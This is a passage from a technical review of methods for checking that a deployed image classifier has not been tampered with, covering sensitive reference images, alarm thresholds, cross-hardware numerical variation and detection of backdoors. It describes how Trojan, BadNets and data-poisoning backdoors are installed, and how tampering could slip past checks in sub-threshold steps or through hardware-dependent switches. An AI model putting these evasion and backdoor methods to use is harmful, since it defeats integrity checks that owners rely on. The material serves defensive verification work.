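Bai and colleagues offer a proof that images become more sensitive as K grows. They measure the sensitivity of an image by the cross-entropy between the original prediction $y$ and the prediction after tampering, $y + \Delta y$, averaged over possible alterations:

$$S(x) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_i (y_i+\Delta y_i)\log y_i\Big]$$

They then assume that tampering is equally likely to push the local boundary in any direction, so that the expected change in each probability is zero. The terms with $\Delta y_i$ drop out, leaving

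$$S(x) = -\sum_i y_i \log y_i$$

This is the entropy of the original prediction. It equals log K for a K-way tie, so it increases with K, which completes the proof.

But the result no longer depends on the tampering. An unaltered model, for which every $\Delta y_i$ is zero, gets exactly the same score, so an image with a ten-way tie has a sensitivity of log 10 even if nothing has changed. This happens because the cross-entropy between two identical predictions is not zero. Subtracting the entropy of the new prediction would leave the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. The average divergence depends on how widely the altered predictions scatter around the original, and the proof's assumption covers only their mean. The proof therefore shows that ties between more classes have higher entropy, but not that labels flip more often at those ties.

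A simpler argument does support the claim about labels, under a stronger assumption. Suppose that K classes are tied except for one's negligible lead, and that tampering shifts their scores by independent random amounts from the same distribution. Each class is then equally likely to score highest, so the recorded label stays the same with probability 1/K and the change rate is 1 − 1/K.

The 2019 method maximises the average squared change in the probabilities. Under the same assumption, this average is s²(K − 1)/K² for score shifts with variance s².

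| Classes tied | Entropy | Chance of a new label | Squared change in probabilities, for s² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 75% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 90% | 0.09 |

The last two columns move in opposite directions as K grows. A tie between more classes makes the label more likely to change, but each class's probability changes less. A large K therefore suits an owner who can see only labels, but not necessarily one who compares probabilities.

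Real tampering doesn't necessarily shift the scores independently or by similar amounts, so the case for a large K rests on experiments. Bai and colleagues found higher detection rates with larger K on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, for example, the detection rate for a small targeted alteration with a single image rose from 35.7% at K = 2 to 65.2% at K = 10, though both rates are lower than the symmetric argument predicts.

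### Steep boundaries and pairs of images

The formula for the label's chance of changing contains the gap m and the gradient length ‖g‖. The methods that seek boundaries shrink the gap. Lengthening the gradient also helps, because the same tampering then moves the scores further, and an image slightly off the boundary can still change label. *SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines the two by placing images near steep parts of the decision boundary, where the outputs react strongly to tampering. It also chooses images that together cover more of the boundary, so tampering is less likely to move only parts that no image tests.

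*SDBF* reports that its method is more sensitive and more efficient than earlier label-only methods. Three of its authors had also worked on IBSF. Its conference abstract describes existing boundary-based methods as conceptual and short on theory, which is consistent with the gap in the earlier proof.

Gao and colleagues also look for steep places, but they put an image on each side of the boundary. They add a small layer after the model's output that turns its N class scores into two. A secret key sets the weights of this layer, so each customer can have a different one. They start from random pixels and adjust them to even out the two scores and increase the activations, a substitute for maximising the gradient that takes less computation. They then move the image across the boundary in very small steps and keep the last image before the crossing and the first after it. If the boundary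 moves in either direction by more than the gap between these two images, one of them changes label.

The pairs can react to extremely small changes. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network with a learning rate of one billionth, 78% of their pairs detected the change, compared with 40% and 49% of the pairs from two earlier methods. No ordinary test image changed label. But at the lowest learning rate they tried on the traffic-sign network, one hundred-millionth, 51% of their pairs detected the change, compared with 72% and 76% for the earlier methods.

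The extra layer needs all N class scores, so an owner who receives only the top label cannot apply it. The paired images also need more precision than an ordinary picture file offers. For two of the three networks, the crossing step was one millionth of the pixel range. An 8-bit image stores only 256 levels per colour, so saving a pair as 8-bit images moves each pixel by up to 0.002 of that range, or about 2,000 times the step. Both images could easily land on the same side of the boundary. Any method that places images very close to a boundary has this problem, though usually less severely. The owner should save each image in the format that will be used to send it, load it again, and only then record the trusted original's output.

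### Learning from altered copies, or altering the original

MiSentry, published in 2024, targets disagreement between models rather than boundaries. According to *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, it adjusts natural images to maximise the disagreement between the original model's predictions and those of a collection of modified versions. It does this with meta-learning, a family of techniques that train on many related tasks to do well on new ones. The hope is that images that expose the modifications in the collection will also expose others.

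Building the images using a collection of altered copies of the model avoids the assumption that tampering is random in every direction. If pruning tends to change certain weights, the pruned copies will change them too, and the images will become sensitive to those changes. However, the owner has to make the copies first, and the images may miss tampering unlike anything in the collection. Testing the finished images on a type of alteration left out of the collection would show how serious this second problem is for a particular model.

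The owner can also make the model itself easier to check by training a fragile watermark into it before deployment. This is a pattern that later changes to the model will destroy. *DeepAuth*, by Lao, Zhao and colleagues, embeds a fragile signature that is unique to each model. Unlike the other methods, embedding a watermark changes the trusted original, and Bai and colleagues warn in their IBSF paper that this can reduce its performance. Gao and colleagues also use the term "fragile watermark" for their image pairs, although their method does not retrain the model.

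### What the images cost to build

Bai and colleagues timed IBSF, PublicCheck and the 2019 method on the same NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card. The table gives the time per image in seconds.

| Network and images | IBSF | PublicCheck | 2019 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 1.32 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 3.71 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 3.91 | 17.12 | 141.36 |
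| ViT-L-32, ImageNet | 8.41 | 18.12 | 193.21 |

The 2019 method is slow because its objective contains a gradient, so improving the image requires differentiating a second time. It also does this separately for every class, and ImageNet has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR-10. IBSF needs only the gradient of a single number with respect to the pixels. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, IBSF used 0.82 GB of graphics memory, compared with 4.21 GB for PublicCheck and 7.06 GB for the 2019 method.

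Other timings differ widely. He and colleagues report 3.2 seconds per image on an older card. Wang and colleagues, who tested the 2019 method on face images, needed about 30 seconds for each candidate, or 369 seconds for each image kept after selecting 10 from 100. They compare this with about one second for PublicCheck, but that figure is for the loosest noise setting, at which the check needs nine images to reach 100% detection. At the default setting, five images are enough, but each face image takes about nine seconds. None of these figures include the one-time training of the autoencoder that PublicCheck requires.

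Even at 141 seconds per image, a set of ten takes only 24 minutes to generate. Generation time matters more when the owner uses each image once and then discards it, or selects a few from a large pool. A pool of 500 images for ResNet50 on ImageNet would take nearly 20 hours with the 2019 method and about 33 minutes with IBSF.

### Detecting compression and bit flips

He et al. tested compression on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 classifier. They made the model four times smaller by storing its weights at lower precision, then retrained it so that accuracy fell only from 87.59% to 86.94%. With label-only access, one sensitive input detected the change 51% of the time, close to the limit for an input tied between two classes. Detection rose to 84.4% with two sensitive inputs, 95.3% with three and 99.96% with eight. Reaching 99% with ordinary test images took 126 queries, which implies that about 3.6%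 of them change label. The paper's results aren't entirely consistent, since another table lists 18 sensitive inputs, not eight, for 99.9% detection. Both numbers are far below the 189 ordinary images listed in the same table.

Wang and colleagues pruned 15% to 24% of the weights from several networks and retrained them, which changed the networks' accuracy by less than two percentage points. Two PublicCheck images detected about 97% of the changes on the digit reader and 98% on CIFAR-10, and five detected all of them. Randomly chosen images detected only 10% to 15%.

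On CIFAR-10, a single image had a detection rate of 57%. Two images drawn independently would reach at most 82%, well short of the reported 98%, so either the second image complemented the first or the two figures come from different procedures. Wang and colleagues also credit the 2019 method with 84.4% for two images under the same compression settings. That is the same figure He and colleagues published for a different network, which they compressed by reducing precision, so the two methods may not have been compared under the same conditions.

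Their explanation for the older method's weakness is still plausible. The 2019 method builds images that are most sensitive to the weights with the most influence on the network's activations, and pruning would leave those weights in place because it removes the ones with little influence. An image on a decision boundary, by contrast, reacts to any change that moves the boundary at that point, whichever weights cause it.

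Bai and colleagues pruned 20% of each network and fine-tuned the rest. In a separate test, they flipped the single bit that did the most damage. With five images and K above 8 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, or above 6 on ImageNet, IBSF detected every altered model in these and their other tests, including backdoors. However, they used only ten altered models for each type of tampering, testing them repeatedly with different images. If a quarter of all such alterations were undetectable with any five images, ten random examples would still have about a 6% chance of including none of them.

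The bit-flip test is also easy, because a flip chosen to ruin accuracy changes so many labels that a handful of ordinary photographs would expose it. Random flips, as in the hardware tests described earlier, are much harder to detect. Built images should detect them better than selected photographs do, but success against the most damaging flip doesn't show that they do. The first-order expansion also gives little guidance on large flips, because it describes small changes in the weights and flipping a top exponent bit makes a very large one.

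Gao and colleagues report that their image pairs still worked well with only 0.1% of a network pruned. On 8-bit quantization, their pairs did not clearly beat random pairs of images from the earlier methods. They suspect this is because the two images in a random pair can react independently, whereas the two images in each of their own pairs are at almost the same place.

### Matching the method to the available access

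Most owners have the weights of the trusted original, and many services return only a label. In these conditions, IBSF is the most practical starting point because it is quick, leaves the model unchanged and has published code. Owners should build images with several values of K, including large ones, and test which work best on altered copies of the model. SDBF may improve on IBSF, but the evidence comes from its developers.

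The 2019 objective is better suited to a service that returns probabilities for every class than to one that returns only labels, because it maximises the quantity that the owner will compare. The computation it requires is tolerable for a model with few classes. Gao and colleagues' pairs also require the interface to accept pixel values at full precision, and because they look like noise, they are better suited to checking an honest provider than a dishonest one.

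An owner who expects a specific kind of tampering, such as compression by a provider, can make altered copies of the model and use them to build the images, as in MiSentry or the second version of PublicCheck. A fragile watermark suits only someone who can still retrain the model and accept a possible loss of accuracy.

PublicCheck suits people who can query the original model but not inspect its internals. Wang and colleagues intend it for brokers who sell access to other companies' models, and for models that arrive as sealed programs or do not use gradients. Bai and colleagues reply in the IBSF paper that this advantage is negligible, since the owner or a delegate with full access can build the images and pass them to a trusted third party. They add that someone who builds images only through queries cannot confirm that the model answering them is intact. A broker should therefore build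 the images from a copy obtained directly from the developer, before the model goes to the provider.

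## Measuring deviation and setting the alarm threshold

An unaltered model's outputs can shift when it is moved to another processor or when a different program loads the same picture. Images built to be sensitive to tampering are also sensitive to these shifts, so raising the alarm at a single changed label can cause false alarms. The owner therefore has to choose a measure of deviation and decide how much to tolerate.

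### Measures of deviation

With label-only access, the owner can count the changed labels or use the share Δ defined earlier.

A service that returns probabilities allows finer measures of deviation. The table gives, to four decimal places, the figures for the first photograph in the earlier face-recogniser example.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded probability | 0.6590 | 0.2424 | 0.0986 |
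| Probability after tampering | 0.5955 | 0.2957 | 0.1088 |
| Difference | −0.0635 | +0.0533 | +0.0102 |

The label is still Ana, so the number of changed labels is zero. The largest difference is 0.0635. The Euclidean distance combines the changes in all the classes:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_c (p_c - q_c)^2} = 0.0835$$

Here $p_c$ is the recorded probability of class $c$ and $q_c$ the deployed model's. The owner can also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

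$$D = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c} = 0.0089$$

The largest difference is the easiest to interpret. The Euclidean distance is more useful for a model with many classes, where small changes add up. The divergence gives more weight to a small shift in an unlikely class, about ten times as much at a probability of 5% as at 50%. This helps expose tampering that favours an unlikely class, but it also magnifies harmless noise there. If the service rounds a probability down to zero, the divergence can become infinite, so the owner has to set a small minimum value for every $q_c$.

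Rounding also affects the other measures. If a service reports two decimal places, a shift from 0.661 to 0.664 disappears, while a shift from 0.6649 to 0.6651 looks like a change of 0.01. A threshold below the rounding step therefore has the same effect as raising an alarm at any reported difference.

For a set of images, the owner can use either the largest deviation or the average. The largest is better at exposing tampering that affects only a few images, and the average is better at exposing tampering that causes a small deviation on every image.

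PAIML's *Canary Regression Testing*, example code for storing test inputs with their expected outputs, measures deviation by the largest difference between an output value and its recorded value. An input passes if this difference is within one millionth. One of the code's tests raises the tolerance to 100, and the check then passes a model with an altered weight. Whether one millionth is sensible depends on how much an unaltered model's outputs vary.

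### When a false alarm is impossible

The claim by Le Merrer and Trédan that a false alarm cannot happen holds on the condition that the original model is deterministic.

*Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) separates two properties that this condition can cover. Inference is deterministic if the same model and input always give the same output on the same platform, and consistent if they give the same output on every platform. Determinism is enough if the owner recorded the outputs on the platform that later answers the queries. An owner who recorded them on an office computer and deployed the model in a cloud service also needs consistency. With label-only access, the probabilities may vary as long as no label changes.

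Computers often fall short of both properties because they round numbers. Schlögl and colleagues illustrate this with arithmetic that keeps only one significant digit. Adding 7 and 4 gives 11, which rounds to 10, and subtracting 5 leaves 5. Subtracting 5 from 4 first and then adding 7 gives 6. Real processors keep many more digits, but a network adds up millions of numbers, and different processors add them in different orders.

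*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example on real hardware. Adding up the squares of 10,000 numbers, each equal to 0.01, should give exactly 1, but an NVIDIA A100 returned 0.99999994 and the newer H100 returned 0.99999905.

### How far unaltered copies disagree

Schlögl and colleagues ran three image classifiers on 75 combinations of processor, core count and memory. They got up to 26 different sets of probabilities for a single model and input.

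Across the 64 platforms without a GPU, each model gave between 3 and 16 different outputs, but each platform always gave the same output for a given model. Most of the variation came from instructions that process several numbers at once. Newer processors handle more numbers per instruction, so they group the additions differently. The number of cores also mattered, because it determines how the processor divides the work. Two cloud machines with the same type of processor can therefore give different outputs if one has more cores.

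On the 11 GPU platforms, 39 of 99 outputs were not repeatable. TensorFlow, the software that ran the models, can compute a convolution in several ways. At the start of a session, it times each once on the GPU and keeps the fastest, so a brief delay elsewhere in the machine can change which one it keeps. On one NVIDIA P100, 33 fresh sessions with the same model and image produced four different outputs.

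GPU results do not always vary between runs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports no difference between ten runs of a language model on each of seven GPU types. GPUs of the same generation also matched each other exactly, but different generations did not. The language model has no convolutions to time, which probably explains some of the contrast with the P100.

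Some variation is too rare to show up in a few repeated runs. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a comparison of AI chips, describes an operation that, when its list of positions contained duplicates, always gave the same output on NVIDIA hardware but gave three different outputs over 10,000 runs on AMD hardware.

The precision of the arithmetic also affects how many different outputs a network produces across platforms. When Schlögl and colleagues ran one network on a group of CPU platforms, they found nine different outputs in 32-bit arithmetic, three in 16-bit and four in 64-bit. Sixteen-bit rounding hides many small differences, and the extra bits in 64-bit arithmetic make rounding easier to avoid. Each count compares platforms running at the same precision. Switching a deployed model from 32 to 16 bits is a separate change, and the owner has to decide beforehand whether to permit it or treat it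 as tampering.

Batch size, the number of images the service processes together, can also change the order of the additions. Möller and colleagues used a batch size of one in their main experiments to avoid this effect. For language models, *The Integer Alibi* (2026) cites experiments by Yuan and others in which batch size, precision, and the type and number of GPUs all materially changed the outputs.

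Differences in arithmetic alone usually change a model's output very little. Schlögl and colleagues show an ordinary picture of a shirt for which two Intel processors gave a probability of 0.98742348 and an AMD processor gave 0.98742346. They report that such differences rarely change the label assigned to a natural image.

### Loading the picture can matter more than the arithmetic

Before a photograph reaches the network, software unpacks the file, resizes the picture and sometimes converts its colours. Each step can alter pixel values. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of differences between training and deployment systems, describes how four common programs for unpacking JPEG files produce different pixels from the same file, partly because some take shortcuts to save time. It also covers 11 ways of resizing a picture, and colour formats that some hardware uses to save memory.

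*Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (Wang, Li et al., 2021) found that different ways of decoding and resizing images changed a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by 1% to 5%. *SysNoise*, which also varied numerical precision and the network's internal operations, reports accuracy losses of up to 9.97% for image classifiers.

If a provider's new image-loading software lowers accuracy by five points, it has changed at least 5% of the labels, and possibly more, because some changes cancel out in the accuracy score. The backdoor in Le Merrer and Trédan's digit reader changed about the same share, so counting changed labels may not distinguish a backdoor from a software update.

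Shocher (2026) points out in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* that halving a picture's size twice generally gives a different result from reducing it to a quarter in one step. So if an owner shrinks the reference inputs before sending them, the resulting pixels may differ from those the service would produce by shrinking the originals itself.

The owner can avoid much of this by sending lossless files, such as PNG, at the size the network expects. The recorded outputs should still come from the complete process, including any resizing or colour conversion that the service always performs.

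### What *No Soundness in the Real World* shows

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show how much the deployment environment can change a network's output if someone designs the network to exploit it. They took a digit reader and added a few neurons whose output depends on rounding. For example, 32-bit arithmetic cannot store 2²⁴ + 1, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0, while 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. They used such differences to switch the network between its normal answers and wrong ones.

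One of these networks labelled 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another network's accuracy depended on the order of additions. On a GPU running PyTorch, it scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten. On a CPU running a different library, Flux, batch size had the opposite effect. A third network scored 98.11% in all eight environments tested, though some other orders of addition would still have made it fail.

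Szász and colleagues also tested verifiers, programs meant to prove that a network's label stays the same for every input within a small region. Every verifier missed at least two of the four networks they had prepared. Slides from Continental (2026) announce a verifier that accounts for the order of additions, but its developers had not published it as of February 2026. Möller and colleagues show that an attacker can also prepare a classifier to mislabel a chosen picture on one type of GPU but not on another.

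Ordinary networks don't contain such switches, so these results don't indicate how often a legitimate change of environment will cause a false alarm. They do show that identical weights don't guarantee identical behaviour. If a service processes customers' pictures in batches of ten but the reference inputs one at a time, the check tests a different computation from the one customers rely on. The service should therefore process reference inputs in the same way as normal traffic.

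### Sensitive inputs also react to harmless differences

Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021), in *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*, used images near a decision boundary to identify processors. They moved images towards a boundary until the top two probabilities differed by as little as a hundred-millionth or they had taken 300 steps. The same model then gave different labels on different CPUs for 48 of 100 handwritten digits, 12 of 100 pictures of clothes and 3 of 100 CIFAR-10 images.

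*iNNformant* (Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme, 2021) reports that one altered picture of a shirt was labeled Shirt on an AMD Rome processor, with a probability of 50.00011%, but Coat on an Intel Sandy Bridge processor, with a probability of 49.99996%. Because Coat ranked first on the Intel processor, the probability of Shirt must have been at least 0.0000015 lower there than on the AMD processor. The one-millionth tolerance in PAIML's code would have flagged this harmless difference as a changed model.

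The choice of mathematical library can have the same effect. In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) built inputs that exploit differences between libraries from Intel, NVIDIA and Apple. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, gives the example of a picture that the same model labels "cat" with Intel's library and "dog" with NVIDIA's.

These results don't rule out sensitive inputs, but an image should be no closer to the boundary than necessary. Suppose that a change of processor typically shifts the gap between the top two scores by 0.000001, and tampering typically shifts it by 0.1. An image exactly on the boundary changes label half the time in either case. A gap of 0.001 is 1,000 times the typical shift from a new processor, so an image with that gap will practically never change label and cause a false alarm when the processor changes. By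 the formula in the previous section, tampering still changes its label 49.6% of the time, almost as often as for an image exactly on the boundary.

The solution works because the tampering in this example shifts the scores 100,000 times as much as harmless changes do. If the service might also change its image-loading software, a typical harmless shift could be 0.05. An image with a gap of 0.1 would then change label 2.3% of the time without tampering and 16% of the time with it, and a smaller gap would raise both rates. Tampering is hard to detect with any images if it shifts the scores no more than a permitted change does.

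### Reducing the variation first

An owner with some control over the deployment can reduce the harmless differences before setting a threshold. Schlögl and colleagues mention a TensorFlow option that makes the software use the first available convolution method instead of the fastest. The choice then no longer depends on a timing test, but GPUs of different types may still use different methods.

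The owner can also prepare the calculation in advance. TensorFlow Lite, a version of TensorFlow for small devices, can store a fixed plan of the operations. In the *Forensicability* experiments, Schlögl and colleagues found that a stored plan gave identical results on all three machines they tested. Plans made on different machines often gave different results, even when run on the same machine. The owner should therefore make one plan and ship it with the model, so that devices don't each make their own.

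Integer arithmetic also helps, because adding whole numbers gives the same sum in any order as long as no sum overflows. Schlögl and colleagues cite reports that converting a model to fixed-point integers removes all the deviations. Because the conversion changes the model, the owner has to do it before recording the outputs.

### A calibration procedure

The owner can set the threshold by measuring how much the trusted original varies in practice. An owner without a trusted original has to use separately trained models instead, which a later section covers.

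1. List the permitted environments. Each entry should specify the processor and number of cores, the software versions, the precision, the batch size and the way the service loads images.
2. Run the trusted original in each environment on more candidate images than the final set needs. Restart the software between runs, because some of the variation appears only in a new session.
3. For every image, record how often the label changes and, if the service returns probabilities, how far they move from the recorded ones.
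4. Drop the unstable images, such as those whose label changed in any of these runs.
5. Choose a false alarm rate, based on how often the check will run and how much work an alarm causes.
6. Run the trusted original again on the remaining images, and set the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within the chosen rate in every permitted environment.
7. Measure the detection rate on altered copies of the model that played no part in building the images or choosing the threshold.

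Step 6 needs new runs because step 4 removes every image that changed label in the old ones. The old runs therefore show no label changes among the remaining images, even though some of those may be slightly unstable. An image that kept its label in 33 sessions could still plausibly change label in up to 9% of sessions. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 stable sessions.

To set a threshold for probabilities, the owner can collect 99 deviations from unaltered runs and place the threshold just above the largest. The chance that the next unaltered run reaches it is then at most 1%, provided all 100 runs are independent draws from the same conditions. Repeating the test 99 times on one deterministic processor gives the same deviation each time and gives no information about other processors. In that case, the number of different environments matters more than the number of repeats.

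Outputs vary more for some images than for others, so it helps to divide each image's deviation by its normal spread. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* uses a similar ratio, dividing the distance caused by a mismatched setting by the average distance between unaltered runs on different hardware. The mismatch stands out from the hardware differences only when this ratio is far above one. If an image's outputs never varied during calibration, the owner has to substitute a small minimum spread to avoid dividing by zero.

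An owner who knows which environment the deployed copy is running in can compare its outputs with those recorded in that environment. This allows a much lower threshold than one that covers every permitted environment. An owner who doesn't know can store a full set of outputs for each environment and measure the distance to the nearest set. All of the copy's outputs should be compared with the same stored set, because choosing the best match separately for each image would make it easier for a tampered model to pass.

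For step 7, the altered copies should include the mildest tampering that the owner wants to detect, and at least one type that was not used to build the images. The owner should report the detection rate for each type separately, because an average can hide a type that the check always misses. If the check detects all of 59 independently altered copies of one type, the query-count formula from earlier gives 95% confidence that it detects at least 95% of such alterations. An owner who then adjusts the threshold to improve the result needs new altered copies to test it again.

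### The threshold for a set of 100 images

Suppose that the final set has 100 images, each of which has a 0.5% chance of changing label when nobody has altered the model. For the tampering that the owner wants to detect, the change rate is 5%. If the images change label independently, the probability of at least $k$ changes among $n$ images is

$$P(\text{at least } k) = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{j} r^j (1-r)^{n-j}$$

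where $r$ is 0.005 for the unaltered model and 0.05 for the altered one. The last column of the table assumes one independent test a day.

| Alarm at | False alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 change | 39% | 99.4% | 144 |
| 2 changes | 9.0% | 96.3% | 33 |
| 3 changes | 1.4% | 88% | 5 |
| 4 changes | 0.17% | 74% | 0.6 |
| 5 changes | 0.016% | 56% | 0.06 |

Raising the alarm at a single change, as Le Merrer and Trédan do, would produce a false alarm in about 40% of tests. Waiting for three changes would reduce this to 1.4%, but the check would then miss 12% of altered models instead of 0.6%.

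A larger reference set lowers the false alarm rate and raises the detection rate. With 300 images and an alarm at six or more changed labels, the false alarm rate is 0.43% and the detection rate is 99.8%. The expected number of changed labels is 1.5 for the unaltered model and 15 for the altered one, so there is ample room to set a threshold between them.

Using more stable images also helps. If dropping the least stable images reduces the harmless change rate from 0.5% to 0.05%, the owner can set the alarm at two changes on a 100-image set, with a false alarm rate of 0.12%. Detection stays at 96.3% as long as the remaining images are equally sensitive to tampering. The owner has to check this, because the unstable images may also have been the most sensitive.

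The formula assumes that harmless changes affect each image independently, but a new environment can affect many images at once. Suppose that one deployment in 20 uses a different JPEG program that changes 10% of the labels, and that the labels never change in the other 19. The average harmless change rate is still 0.5%, which hides the effect of the JPEG program. With an alarm at three changes, the real false alarm rate is about 5%, not the 1.4% the formula gives. Raising the threshold to five changes lowers it only to 4.9%, although the formula gives 0.016%. The owner would do better to fix the JPEG program, or record separate outputs for it, than to raise the threshold further.

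### Testing every day

At a false alarm rate of 1.4%, daily testing produces about five false alarms a year if the tests are independent, and the chance of a year without one is 0.6%. An owner who wants no more than one false alarm in ten years of daily tests needs a rate below 0.03%, which in the table requires a threshold of five changes. Weekly testing with a threshold of three changes would produce about 0.7 false alarms a year.

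However, tests in a fixed environment usually aren't independent. Schlögl and colleagues confirmed in *iNNformant* that each processor always produced the same outputs, even though outputs differed between processors. The picture that an Intel Sandy Bridge processor labels Coat today will get the same label tomorrow. If three reference inputs change label when a model moves to that processor, the same three will be wrong in every later test and set off the alarm each time, until someone changes the environment or the recorded outputs.

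The 1.4% is then the share of deployments that raise false alarms, rather than the share of days. Suppose an owner has 1,000 devices in different but fixed environments and tests each one daily with the same images. About 14 of them will raise a false alarm every day, and the other 986 never will. The yearly total is about 5,100 alarms, the same as with independent tests, but the owner has only about 14 devices to investigate. A single device has a 98.6% chance of raising no false alarms in a year and a 1.4% chance of raising 365.

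Repeating a test on the same device does little to show whether an alarm was false, because label changes caused by a harmless difference between processors recur just as reliably as those caused by tampering. Running the trusted original in the same environment is more informative. If the original gives the same changed labels there, the environment is enough to explain them.

A GPU that selects its calculation methods when a session starts falls between these two cases. A label change may recur until the software restarts and then disappear. Ten tests in one session may therefore count as only one. Restarting before each test makes the results closer to independent.

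Missed detections can recur in the same way. If an altered model changes only two labels in the 100-image set, testing it daily with the same images will keep giving two changes, and an alarm set at three will never go off. Using new images for each test helps. In the example, two independently drawn sets would detect 98.6% of altered models, compared with 88% for one set, if every altered model has the same 5% change rate. The chance of at least one false alarm also rises, from 1.4% to 2.8%, so the threshold has to depend on the number of tests.

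### Recording new outputs after an authorised update

An authorised update can change the reference outputs as much as tampering does. If the owner retrains, compresses or fine-tunes the model, the new version becomes the trusted original, and the old recorded outputs no longer apply. The decision boundaries also move, so images that were close to a boundary may now be far from one. The owner should therefore reselect or rebuild the sensitive inputs and recalibrate before deploying the update.

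If only the environment changes, such as the processor or a software library, the owner can often keep the same images. The owner runs the original model in the new environment, records its outputs and checks that the images are still stable. The owner should also measure detection again, because a change of framework can make the images less sensitive, as in Meng and Yang's hardware tests.

In both cases, the new outputs must come from a copy that the owner controls, because recording them from the deployed model could make earlier tampering part of the reference. Tampering could also enter the reference if the owner accepted the latest outputs as normal after each small deviation. An attacker could then alter the model in steps, each below the threshold, without the total change raising an alarm.

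The old reference outputs are still useful after an update. If the deployed model matches them and not the new ones, the provider may not have installed the new version, or may have gone back to the old one. The owner should store each set of outputs with the model version, the environment and the date, so that each test compares the deployed copy with the version that is supposed to be running.

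## What the check reveals and misses about targeted backdoors

An alarm threshold is useful only if tampering causes some deviation, and attackers design targeted backdoors to cause none that the owner would notice. An owner who doesn't know the trigger has no reference input that contains it. Even so, researchers who tested the check on standard backdoors detected nearly all of them with five images or fewer, because installing those backdoors also changed the model's answers to images without the trigger.

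### How a backdoor changes answers to other images

An attacker usually installs a backdoor by retraining the model on images that contain the trigger and are labeled as the target class. Retraining adjusts weights that the model also uses for other images. Suppose a sticker on a traffic sign makes one neuron in the next-to-last layer output 5, and retraining raises that neuron's weight for the class "speed limit 100" from 0 to 2. Every sign with the sticker then scores 10 points higher for that class, which is usually enough to decide the label.

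An ordinary sign might make the same neuron output 0.1. This raises the sign's score for "speed limit 100" by only 0.2, so the sign gets that label only if the class was less than 0.2 behind the top-scoring class. Sensitive inputs have gaps this small, so a backdoor can change their labels even though they don't contain its trigger. If the neuron outputs 0 for an image, the image's score doesn't change. A backdoor that relied only on neurons that output 0 without the trigger would not change the scores of trigger-free images, but ordinary retraining changes many weights at once and rarely affects only such neurons unless the attacker aims for it.

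A backdoor's side effect on ordinary images can be large. In a Trojan attack that He and colleagues tested on a VGG-16 face recogniser, the attacker picks neurons with a strong influence on the output and retrains the weights between them and the last layer on images with the trigger. Detecting the altered model 99% of the time took 21 ordinary photographs. By the query-count formula, this means that the attack changed the label of about 20% of ordinary photographs. The backdoor in Le Merrer and Trédan's digit reader changed about 5% of labels.

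He et al. also poisoned the training data of a seven-layer traffic-sign classifier so that it misread stop signs, either as any other sign or specifically as "speed limit 100". Reaching a 99% detection rate took 83 ordinary images in the first case and 77 in the second, which implies that roughly 5.4% and 5.8% of ordinary images changed label. If the 43 classes were equally common, stop signs would make up only 2.3% of the images, so more than half of the changes would have been on signs the attacker wasn't targeting. This is a rough estimate because the classes are not equally common.

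The stop-sign attacks are targeted but have no trigger, because they are meant to affect every stop sign. They succeeded on 98.6% and 87.3% of attempts, so an owner with one or two ordinary stop signs among the reference inputs would probably have noticed. Including a few clear examples of every important class takes little effort and helps against attacks like these, but not against a backdoor that needs a trigger.

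### Detection rates with one, two and five images

The published tests cover three main kinds of attack. The first is the Trojan attack described above. In the second, BadNets, the attacker stamps a small patch on some of the training images, gives them the target label and retrains the model. The third, a targeted attack that Bai and colleagues used to test IBSF, has no trigger and is much smaller. They picked one training image at random, gave it the wrong label that required the least movement in the next-to-last layer, and fine-tuned only the last layer.

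The table gives detection rates for a check that uses only the model's output labels and raises an alarm if even one changes. The PublicCheck figures come from Wang and colleagues, who also included a clean-label backdoor, in which the poisoned training images keep their correct labels.

| Method | Attack | Network and images | 1 image | 2 images | 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 method | Trojan | VGG-16, faces | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
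| 2019 method | Stop sign to any other label | 7 layers, GTSRB | 87.7% | 99.96% | 100% |
| 2019 method | Stop sign to "speed limit 100" | 7 layers, GTSRB | 97.8% | 99.99% | 100% |
| PublicCheck | BadNets, Trojan, clean-label | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| PublicCheck | BadNets, Trojan, clean-label | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 88% | 98% | 100% |
| IBSF, K = 2 | Targeted | ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 35.7% | – | – |
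| IBSF, K = 10 | Targeted | ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 65.2% | – | 100% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the networks and attacks differ. He et al. repeated each test 10,000 times, but they list only one attacked model per row. Their 99.99% result therefore shows that almost any selection of their images detects the Trojan in that model, but it is little evidence of how well the images would detect a different Trojan.

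More detailed answers from the service improve detection as much as more images do. With a single reference image, the miss rate fell from 5.93% to 0.00% when the attacked face recogniser returned its three most probable labels instead of one, and to 0.21% when it returned every class's probability rounded to one decimal place.

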